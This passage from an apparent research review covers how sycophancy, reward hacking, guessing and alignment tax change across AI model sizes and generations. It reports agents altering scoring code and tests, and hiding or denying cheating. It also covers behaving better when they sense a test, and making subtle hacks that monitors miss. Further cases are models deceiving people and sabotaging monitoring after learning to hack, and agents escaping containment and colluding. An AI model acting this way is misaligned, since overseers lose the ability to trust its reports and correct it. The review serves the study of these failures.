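This matters for size trends because smaller models usually get more questions wrong, and all three models here were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. A count of all switches would therefore tend to fall as accuracy improves with size, even if larger models were just as likely to change a right answer.

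However, models don't always defer less when they know more. Pokharel and Agrawal found that Qwen was most accurate in English (70–73% on the two tests they used) but abandoned 63–64% of its right answers there. In Japanese it was less accurate (52–60%) but abandoned only 10–25%. Parameter count can't explain the difference, because both results come from the same model. Qwen may have had more conversational training in English, but the study didn't test this.

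### Other differences between families

Developers change their training recipes over time. Newer models may be trained on more data aimed at reducing sycophancy, and such data removed much of the trend with size in Flan-PaLM. Newer models differ in other ways too, such as having more chatbot conversations in the web text that their base models learn from. Even models in the same family may have different recipes. For example, the four Llama 3 models that Seo and colleagues tested come from three releases.

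Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers, can hide a trend with model size because it passes on the larger model's habits. OLMo 3 7B picked up habits from Qwen3 32B in a similar way when it learned to prefer that model's answers. Small models distilled from larger ones may resemble those larger models more than they resemble other models of their own size.

Parameter counts are also hard to compare because some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their network for each token. One of the Gemma 4 models that Seo and colleagues tested has 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion for each token. It is larger than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model by total parameters but smaller by parameters used per token.

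How a study scores non-answers can also change the trend it finds. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., Nature, 2024) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. Larger models with more training to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but they also often gave wrong answers where earlier models had avoided the question. This change would count as an improvement if a study measured only accuracy, but could count as a decline if it measured only the number of wrong answers.

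A newer model can avoid more questions than an older one. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) asked models to judge claims about what would have happened if events had gone differently. GPT-5.2 rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.2 usually withheld judgment rather than accepting the invalid claims. It said that the answer depended on missing information in 92% of cases, and the test counted this as a failure to reject them.

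## Reward hacking by capable agents

Most current evidence of reward hacking comes from agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line. Developers train them heavily on tasks whose results a program can check, so their hacking is only partly evidence about preference training. Since 2025, evaluators have found more capable agents hacking more often on some tests and less often on others. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models have low rates of hacking on one recent test, but it isn't clear how far that result applies to ordinary use.

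### What tampering with tests shares with flattery

Preference training and training with automatic checks both optimize a model hard against an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. Wang and colleagues sort the resulting exploits by what the policy takes advantage of. In the simplest, the policy exaggerates surface features that raters reward, such as length or deference. In the most elaborate, it alters the tests, logs or tools that the developer uses to check its work.

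Test tampering is a different kind of flaw from flattery. A reward model that favors flattery may accurately reflect raters' taste, but no developer wants an agent to tamper with a test, and a developer who notices the tampering can often close the loophole. Like the traffic agents of Pan and colleagues, a coding agent may also need a certain level of ability before it can hack. Flattery takes almost no ability, so how one flaw changes with model size is a poor guide to how the other does.

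Learned rewards still go wrong at frontier companies. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. It scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained with it mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used those models' answers to train later models, which also mentioned the creatures more often.

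### Exploits of scoring code

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported that agents had altered scoring code or found the stored answers that the code used to check their work. Most of its examples came from OpenAI's o3. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it hacked more than 43 times as often, in at least 30% of runs, and on one problem it hacked in every run.

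METR offers several explanations for the difference. On RE-Bench, the model could read the whole scoring function, which makes flaws easier to exploit and may prompt the model to look for them. Its problems may also be harder, and METR ran the agent with different supporting software. Whatever the cause, the same model can reward hack almost never on one test and often on another, so rates from different tests can't establish a trend.

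Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of this. After o3 planned one of the hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. On one problem, it planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original instructions and in 80% when told not to cheat. The rate was 70% when METR told it not to reward hack, and 95% when METR asked it to use methods the task's designer probably intended. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the differences could easily be chance, but o3 still planned a hack in most runs under every instruction.

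METR thinks its tests are probably more like the tasks on which companies train agents to get high scores than the settings in which they use RLHF. It suggests that more RLHF, in more varied settings, might be enough to stop agents from exploiting automatic scores. But it warns that any reinforcement learning can produce similar behavior. For example, when a judge awards the score, a model can learn to convince the judge that poor work is good.

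### Tasks that only cheating can pass

On ordinary benchmarks, researchers have to decide whether a high score came from a clever solution or a hack. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by altering the tests of existing programming problems so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions imply that a function should return 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if they found a faulty test. A model can then pass only by cheating, so an honest model scores 0%.

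ImpossibleBench altered the tests in two sets of coding problems so that a model could pass only by cheating. LiveCodeBench has short, self-contained exercises, and SWE-bench has real bugs from large software projects. When one expected value was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. When the SWE-bench tests contradicted one another, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

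Among the eight models in the study, the more capable ones generally cheated more. The Claude models were an exception: Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's newer models showed less improvement. The eight models come from three developers and differ in much besides size, so this evidence has the same weaknesses as the comparisons of sycophancy across model families.

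On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions, which asked it to pass all the tests, and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests. o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The instructions METR tried had much less effect, possibly because they mostly forbade cheating without offering the model another way to finish, although the tasks also differed.

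Giving agents a way to stop also worked well on SWE-bench. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for human attention, GPT-5's reward hacking rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Comparing these models without that option would therefore be misleading about how they differ when they have it.

### Ability, tendency and the chance of being caught

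A model that tries to cheat on an impossible task and fails gets the same score as an honest one, so the measured cheating rate depends on both a model's tendency to cheat and its ability to succeed. If researchers find hacks by reading records of the agent's work, the rate also depends on how many hacks they notice. These three factors can change in different directions as models grow.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
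|---|---|---|
| Tries to cheat | 40% | 20% |
| Succeeds when it tries | 25% | 90% |
| Cheats successfully | 10% | 18% |
| Reviewers notice a successful cheat | 90% | 45% |
| Successful cheating that reviewers report | 9% | 8% |

The larger model tries to cheat half as often as the smaller one but succeeds almost twice as often overall, and reviewers would report nearly the same rate for both.

There is good evidence that more capable models are better at reward hacking. The US standards agency NIST looked for cheating on Cybench, a set of security puzzles from past competitions. Solutions to many of the puzzles are online. NIST found only two models that solved puzzles by looking up the answers, o3 and GPT-5, which were newer and more capable than the rest. GPT-5 succeeded this way more often than o3.

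Models that are able to hack their reward don't necessarily learn to do it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to teach hacking to Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by rewarding it during reinforcement learning. Across many training variations, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. Presumably they seldom tried exploits on their own, so training had little to reinforce. The experiment didn't test larger models, which might find exploits without being told to look.

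Once reward hacking earns reward, training can strengthen a model's tendency to do it. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization, that gave o3 information about what people wanted and what its grader would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 favored what the grader would reward, and it did so more strongly as training went on.

A fixed test can also make stronger models look more honest than they are, because they can solve more of it without cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. The hacking rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. According to Rogero's summary, models that didn't hack on the standard tasks sometimes did on harder versions. Impossible tasks avoid this problem because even a stronger model can't pass them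 without cheating.

Detection gets harder as the work gets more complex. Zhong and colleagues asked other models to look for cheating in records known to contain it. These monitors caught 86–89% of it on the short LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model acting as judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. METR compared two detection methods on one set of runs. Together they found five hacks, but both methods caught only two of them.

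Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models examined by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on security tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI reviews records by hand before it publishes capability results. It warns that more capable models could find unforeseen ways to cheat or work harder to conceal it.

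### When learned hacking spreads

A model that learns to hack one test may also learn to misbehave in other ways. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although the training was not meant to teach these behaviors. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Anthropic published a similar finding in August 2026.

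The 2025 study also tested whether preference training could undo the damage. RLHF removed the bad behavior from casual conversations but not from the long, more complex tasks that companies increasingly give to agents. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that the problem was gone. In this case preference training did not cause the hacking, but it only partly remedied the damage.

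A more successful remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that then exploits a test is following its instructions, so rewarding it doesn't also train it to disobey. The developers can still see which tests can be exploited. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works and have since found gaps in it. Anthropic's team recommends it as one defense among several.

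If exploiting tests makes a model more deceptive, even a modest rate of hacking during training could affect its behavior well beyond the tests. But the study compares models that did and didn't learn to hack, so it can't show whether this effect is stronger in larger models.

### Rates in late 2026

The most useful recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. The tracker runs every model through the same 25 scenarios, set in 11 environments, and repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as hacking if it tampers with the scorer, meets its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. Faisal gives these results.

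| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates are all from OpenAI or Anthropic. The estimates are rough, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If each model had 125 runs, a rate of 0.8% would mean one hack. The test clearly separates Astra from Grok, but small differences near the top of the table may be due to chance.

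Claude Opus 5.5's reward hacking rate is less than a third of Claude Opus 5's, and this is the cleanest comparison of successive models. The Gemini 4 models also have much lower rates than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google uses the Flash name for its faster and cheaper models, so the difference may partly reflect the type of model rather than the generation. Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of these models, so neither comparison can show the effect of model size.

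Results from earlier in 2026 looked much worse. Rogero reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 attempting to hack in about 80% of runs on an early version of one set of tasks. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its main set of software tasks with the same supporting software. A change of test alone can greatly affect how often a model cheats, as o3's results on HCAST and RE-Bench show, so the difference between Sol's result and Astra's 0.8% is not enough to conclude that OpenAI solved the problem within six months.

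### More exploits or better training?

On one reading of this evidence, more capable models can find more exploits, so they should hack more. The results from *ImpossibleBench* and NIST support this, and so does a June 2026 study by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. Cursor generally found more hacking in more capable models, though not among the GPT models. In the same study, an automated auditor reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. According to Rogero, the auditor attributed 63% of the successful solutions to finding a known fix rather than working one out. Looking up a fix is often sensible in ordinary programming, so this figure reflects weakness in the test as much as misconduct.

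Greater capability may also make individual hacks more serious even when they become rarer, and a rate that counts every hack equally would not show this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scorer. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in security tests.

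The other reading is that better training and better tests can lower the rate of hacking even as models become more capable. Better tests do help. Zhong and colleagues reduced successful cheating almost to zero by hiding the tests, though honest performance also suffered. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss but left other ways to cheat. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks and presents an automated system that searches for them before anyone relies on the scores. But these measures remove opportunities without changing the tendency to cheat, so an agent may still hack a less secure task.

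Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 took the same test, so better tests can't explain the difference between them. More likely causes are changes in training and some scenarios becoming easier to complete honestly. The wide gaps between companies also suggest that training matters a lot. The two readings are therefore compatible, because a model's ability to hack grows with its capability, while its tendency to hack depends heavily on how its developer trains it.

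### Does a low rate carry over to real work?

The newest models may also hack less in tests because they recognize that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examined this in one environment that tempts models to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, only slightly, from 57% to 53%.

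Even without the added line, Fable 5.2 hacked less than Fable 5.1, so being told about the test can't explain the whole improvement. But the model might have suspected a test anyway. On peralice's full benchmark, which is still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two tied on Gray Swan's test. Fable 5.2 still exploited a weak scorer in an ordinary programming task. The author calls the findings very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work.

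Anthropic's audits point to growing test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the audit records, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice Mythos 5.2 made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little to no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior.

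Awareness of being tested doesn't always reduce hacking. In one of Cursor's examples, an agent inferred from its environment that someone had already solved the problem, so it searched for the fix. A model may be more careful when it recognizes a test of honesty, but more inclined to look up the answer when it recognizes an old programming problem. Published hacking rates could therefore be too high or too low, and by different amounts, depending on what kind of test the model thinks it is taking.

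METR foresaw a related problem in 2025. If developers penalize every hack that a monitor detects, they discourage obvious hacks but reward those the monitor misses. METR therefore advised checking more carefully if blatant hacking stopped, and fixing the flawed scorer instead of punishing the model. Some of Fable 5.2's hacks look subtler. In several runs, the numbers in its description of a solution differed slightly from those in its code, enough to change what the solution did, and peralice at first mistook the grader's warnings for errors. This doesn't show that Anthropic's training made the hacks subtler, but an evaluator who read only the model's description would have missed the discrepancy.

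Records of real work avoid some of these problems because they contain no test for the model to recognize. Rogero describes a study in which Transluce, a research organization, examined coding sessions with real users. It found high rates of agents overstating their success and weakening the checks on their work, with a flagrant or highly consequential case in nearly 2% of sessions. Overstating success resembles a side effect of preference training, since it makes poor work more pleasing to the user. Repeating the review for each new model, on similar tasks, would show whether the fall in test scores is matched in real use.

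## Successive generations of released assistants

Newer assistants are much less likely than those of a few years ago to drop a correct answer when a user questions it. They have not improved similarly on flattery, and leading models released within weeks of one another differ widely in how often they guess. Testing assistants in order of release shows how the products people use behave, but it can't identify what caused any change.

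A new release changes several things at once, so one change can hide the effect of another. Suppose a company's new assistant is larger, which raises its rate of sycophancy by 5 percentage points. New preference data raise the rate by another 10 points, and training to reduce sycophancy lowers it by 25. Overall, the rate falls by 10 points. An analyst who knew only that the model had grown might credit its size for the drop, even though the larger size increased sycophancy.

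Release date doesn't reliably indicate a model's size either. Meta released the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in December 2024, five months after the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

### Fifty findings tested again

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) is the broadest comparison over time. Queen and Zou repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect against release date, then divided the line's value at the end of September 2026 by the effect in the original paper. They counted a finding as expired if this ratio was 0.2 or less. For example, if users' objections overturned 50% of correct answers in the original paper and the line ends at 8%, the ratio is 0.16 and the finding has expired.

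By this rule, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired, including the tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged. The preference for longer answers among models acting as judges had weakened. In the three findings that had grown stronger, models' praise followed a user's preference more closely than in the original experiment, their choices of random numbers were less even, and models acting as judges favored their own answers more.

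Queen and Zou describe the findings that no longer hold as mostly capability failures, and those that still do as mostly matters of preference and judgment. This fits De Marez and colleagues' evidence that knowledge helps tuned models resist false claims, since knowledge doesn't help a model resist praising a poem because the user likes it.

The results on judges matter because developers use models to choose between answers when they build preference data. Judges with a weaker preference for long answers should put less pressure on the next models to pad, but judges with a stronger preference for their own answers could pass on their existing habits. Queen and Zou didn't test either effect.

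The panel includes small and large models, and a trend line plotted against release date can't separate the effect of size from everything else that changed. An effect can disappear on average while some models still show it strongly. Widely cited papers probably report unusually large effects, so some of those effects would look smaller in any replication, even on models of the same age. Developers also know the famous tests and may have trained their models on similar examples.

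The list also contains only flaws that researchers had already noticed. According to Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, the original papers date from late 2022 to late 2025. A flaw that first appeared in 2026 would not be on the list, so the share of expired findings can't show whether models have fewer flaws overall.

Still, the study is a good reason to be careful with older evidence, including much of the evidence on side effects. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

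### Pressure over many turns

A model that withstands a brief challenge may still give in to a persistent user. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having one model play a user who never gives up a mistaken belief. Each conversation began with a question that assumed a false claim or a stereotype, and the simulated user then answered each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The assistant "collapsed" if it stated the mistaken belief as a general truth in its own voice, but not if it only gave advice that relied on the belief.

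| Share of conversations that collapsed | False claims, within 5 turns | False claims, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include a few conversations (2–8%) in which the assistant's first reply did not state the correct fact. In the rest, the assistant stated the fact at first and later abandoned it.

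These rates don't contradict Queen and Zou's result, because a small chance of giving in to each challenge can add up when a user keeps arguing. A model with a 4% chance of giving in to each challenge would pass a one-challenge test almost every time, but over 24 independent challenges it would give in at least once 62% of the time.

More knowledge would not have prevented most of these collapses. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that stoplights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek explained the real mechanism and held out until turn 12, when it agreed. In its reasoning, it had called agreement a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning at the moment of collapse, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of cases, depending on the model and the scenario. Emotional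 appeals weakened the assistant's position on 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for appeals to logic.

SPINE tests one model per company at one date, so it can't show a trend. Repeating it on future models in a comparable way would also be hard, because the result depends on the skill of the simulated user. With fixed scripts, DeepSeek collapsed on 20% of the false claims within five turns, compared with 50% when the simulated user adapted to its replies. Its collapse rate over 25 turns fell from 92% to 75% when a weaker model played the user. A later study with a stronger simulated user could report more sycophancy even if the assistants hadn't changed.

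Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and also judged the replies, which may have biased its own score. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

### Flattery and one-sided advice

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no clear trend by release date in how one-sided models' advice was. They used 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and wrote two opening messages for each. In the $3 example, the user leaned toward sending a substantial amount in one message and little or nothing in the other. They sent all 60 messages to 54 models from eight companies. Another model counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply, and the share of supporting arguments served as the measure of one-sidedness.

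That measure could miss a modest change. About a quarter of replies contained no arguments either way, and Conlon and Schwardmann scored these as 50% supportive, which pulls every model's score toward 50%. The test also covers only the first reply, and it measures the balance of arguments more than praise. So models could have become more likely to echo a user's taste, as Queen and Zou report, while the balance of arguments stayed the same.

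Results can also vary widely within one company even when the average across companies is flat. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini from three generations on 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy, such as demands for praise or questions with a false premise. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5.

| Model | Average sycophancy score |
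|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.94 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1.53 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 1.46 |

Sycophancy rose from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 and fell again in 3.0. The best Gemini 3.0 version scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Pro, Google's more capable line, was more sycophantic than the cheaper Flash in generation 2.5 but slightly less so in 3.0. Someone who tested only one of these generations could have found that sycophancy rises with capability or that it falls, depending on the generation.

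The correlation between an answer's sycophancy and its untruthfulness did get steadily worse, rising from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.50 over the three generations, so sycophancy in newer models was more likely to come with falsehoods.

These averages include runs in which Keough instructed the models to correct false premises. Without such instructions, the average rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in 2.5, an increase large enough to take seriously. The gap between 1.42 and 1.43 is too small to interpret, especially as the judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the version with the lowest score. Keough found no sign that the judge favored its own generation, but the human check on its scores was weak because the five raters included Keough and three family members.

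Across all the models, a short instruction to put truth before agreement lowered the average from 2.21 to 1.16, a bigger change than the rise between generations 2.0 and 2.5. A company could therefore make a product look a generation better or worse by editing its hidden instructions.

### Comparison with human advisers

Sycophancy can be high even if it isn't rising. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice that people had also answered. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, reports that the human advisers endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time, and that the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average.

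Many English-language reports describe the gap as "49% more often", which would put the models at 58%, compared with 39% for humans. Lee argues that the gap is instead 49 percentage points, because the most supportive model, one of Meta's Llama models, reached 94%, or 55 points above the human figure.

The models also judged about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Most commenters had blamed the poster in each story, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Reddit commenters may be harsher than friends would be, so the models weren't necessarily wrong in those cases.

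Companies' incentive to close this gap depends on what users want, and the experimental results seem to conflict. In two experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng (2025) found that sycophantic models left participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, but participants still rated the sycophantic answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study of 1,510 American adults, participants considered a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again.

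But Cheng's experiments compared a sycophantic model with one that avoided sycophancy, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with one told to be even more supportive. Both results make sense if people like roughly the amount of support that assistants already give. The topics may also matter, since people probably want support more in a quarrel than in a decision about savings. If people do like the current amount of support, companies have little commercial reason to increase or reduce flattery, which would help explain the flat trend.

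The level of sycophancy also isn't a direct measure of harm. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Conlon and Schwardmann think it raised enough points people had overlooked to outweigh its bias. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect on the gap between these groups' choices, so the added sycophancy canceled most of the benefit.

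### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In at least one case, a company accidentally made its assistant more flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days, after users complained that the chatbot praised all their ideas, even plainly harmful ones. According to Губайловский, OpenAI acknowledged that its training had relied too heavily on users' immediate likes and dislikes, so the model learned to please people instead of helping them.

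Willison (2025) quotes a later post in which OpenAI concluded that "personality and other behavioral issues should be launch blocking", meaning that they should be enough to stop a release. OpenAI also wrote that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had become much more common than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

The flattery rose and fell within days while the model was still GPT-4o, so a new generation can't explain it. OpenAI's explanation points to the preference signal. Likes and dislikes come from the people who asked the questions, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias toward agreement to be strongest in that setting. A plot of sycophancy by model name can mislead, because two tests of "GPT-4o" a week apart during this episode could have measured quite different models.

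### The model and the product

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, and users got less flattery, though how much less depends on where researchers test the models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience, with another model writing the user's messages. Research assistants pasted the messages by hand into the ChatGPT website for half of the conversations. The other half went through the API, the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. Two human graders scored each reply for flattery, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions.

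On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much of this behavior per turn as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o's score was nearly twice as high as on the website, while GPT-5's was lower. A study that used only the API would therefore have overstated the improvement that ordinary users saw by a factor of about two or more. Even GPT-5 remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

When the team tested one API version again two months later, its behavior had reversed. The study has only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the graders agreed only moderately on individual behaviors. But a reversal under the same model name is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer a trend from published results.

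Other features of a product can matter as much as the model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people to test how having information about a user affects a model's answers. Profiles like those a memory feature stores caused the largest increase in overly affirmative answers, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding memory to an assistant could therefore make it more sycophantic without retraining. Most benchmarks would miss this effect because they start each conversation with no prior context.

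### Guessing in late 2026

How often a model guesses also varies far more between companies than release dates would suggest. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model can't answer correctly that it attempts anyway. The firm's November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

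All four models were current in the same season, so age can't explain a range from 4% to 59%. Tests that reward guessing put the same pressure on every company, so the differences probably come from how each company trains its models to decline to answer. Capability doesn't explain the range either, since Carbon beat Argon, its predecessor, on the firm's overall index but guessed nearly three times as often. Effort settings may account for part of the spread, since Astra and Opus ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort.

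A high rate of guessing doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 30, giving about 18 wrong answers. A weaker model that answers 40 correctly and guesses on 30% of the other 60 also gives 18. A company can therefore reduce wrong answers by making its model more knowledgeable, even if the model still guesses just as often on the questions it can't answer.

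The ranking on guessing is also nearly the reverse of Gray Swan's ranking on reward hacking, so a company's progress on one side effect poorly predicts its progress on another.

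## What it costs to correct side effects as models grow

A side effect can be stronger in a larger model and still be easier to correct with further training. The difficulty depends on how many examples the model needs to learn a different behavior and how much it forgets during that training. Larger models usually forget less, and for some side effects they also need fewer examples.

### Lost ability

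Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the loss of ability that preference training causes. For example, an assistant may be politer than its base model but answer fewer trivia questions correctly. The best-known result on model size comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which Bai, Jones and colleagues applied RLHF to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. When the prompt contained no solved examples, RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With solved examples in the prompt, the two large models scored about the same before and after RLHF.

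Programming scores followed the same pattern. But adding a couple of code examples to the prompt helped the largest base model slightly more than RLHF did. So in the larger models, RLHF probably made existing skills easier to use rather than adding new ones.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had already found something similar without preference training, using a prompt that made the model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt lowered small models' coding scores and raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models, but models of every size got slightly worse at predicting the last word of a passage. Some of the drop in small models' performance may therefore come from acting as an assistant, regardless of the method used to make them do so.

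Bai and colleagues think larger models lose less performance partly because they forget less when they learn something new. Their comparison may also have favored the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, because people gave the feedback while talking to models of that size. The preferred answers were close to what that model already wrote, while smaller models had to learn from text unlike their own.

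Larger reward models also handled conflicting goals better. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

Newer evidence points the same way, but with a much lower size threshold. Canale trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes to correct several faults, and only the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, lost accuracy on the MMLU exam questions. These corrections were far lighter than a full round of RLHF, so they don't show that a modern model with 3 billion parameters would go through RLHF without losing accuracy.

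*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports that better training data eliminated the alignment tax between generations of Qwen models. But it infers the tax from correlations between benchmark scores instead of measuring what a model loses in training. Forgetting is still a problem under DPO, so *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for ways to choose preference pairs that cause less of it.

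### Training needed to reach a fixed target

Canale mainly aimed to measure how much training each model needed to reach the same target. The preregistered study used Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and covered three faults that any user could see.

The sycophancy target was for the model to match the invented user's view on the Perez questions at most 55% of the time. In one training example, a journalist named Julia doubts the value of language research and asks whether it will do good. The correct response was whatever the model had answered without Julia's introduction.

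A model met the truthfulness target if it chose the false answer to questions about common misconceptions at most 10% of the time. It met the target for stated dispositions if it gave a risky answer at most 5% of the time to questions such as whether it wanted to run its own small country.

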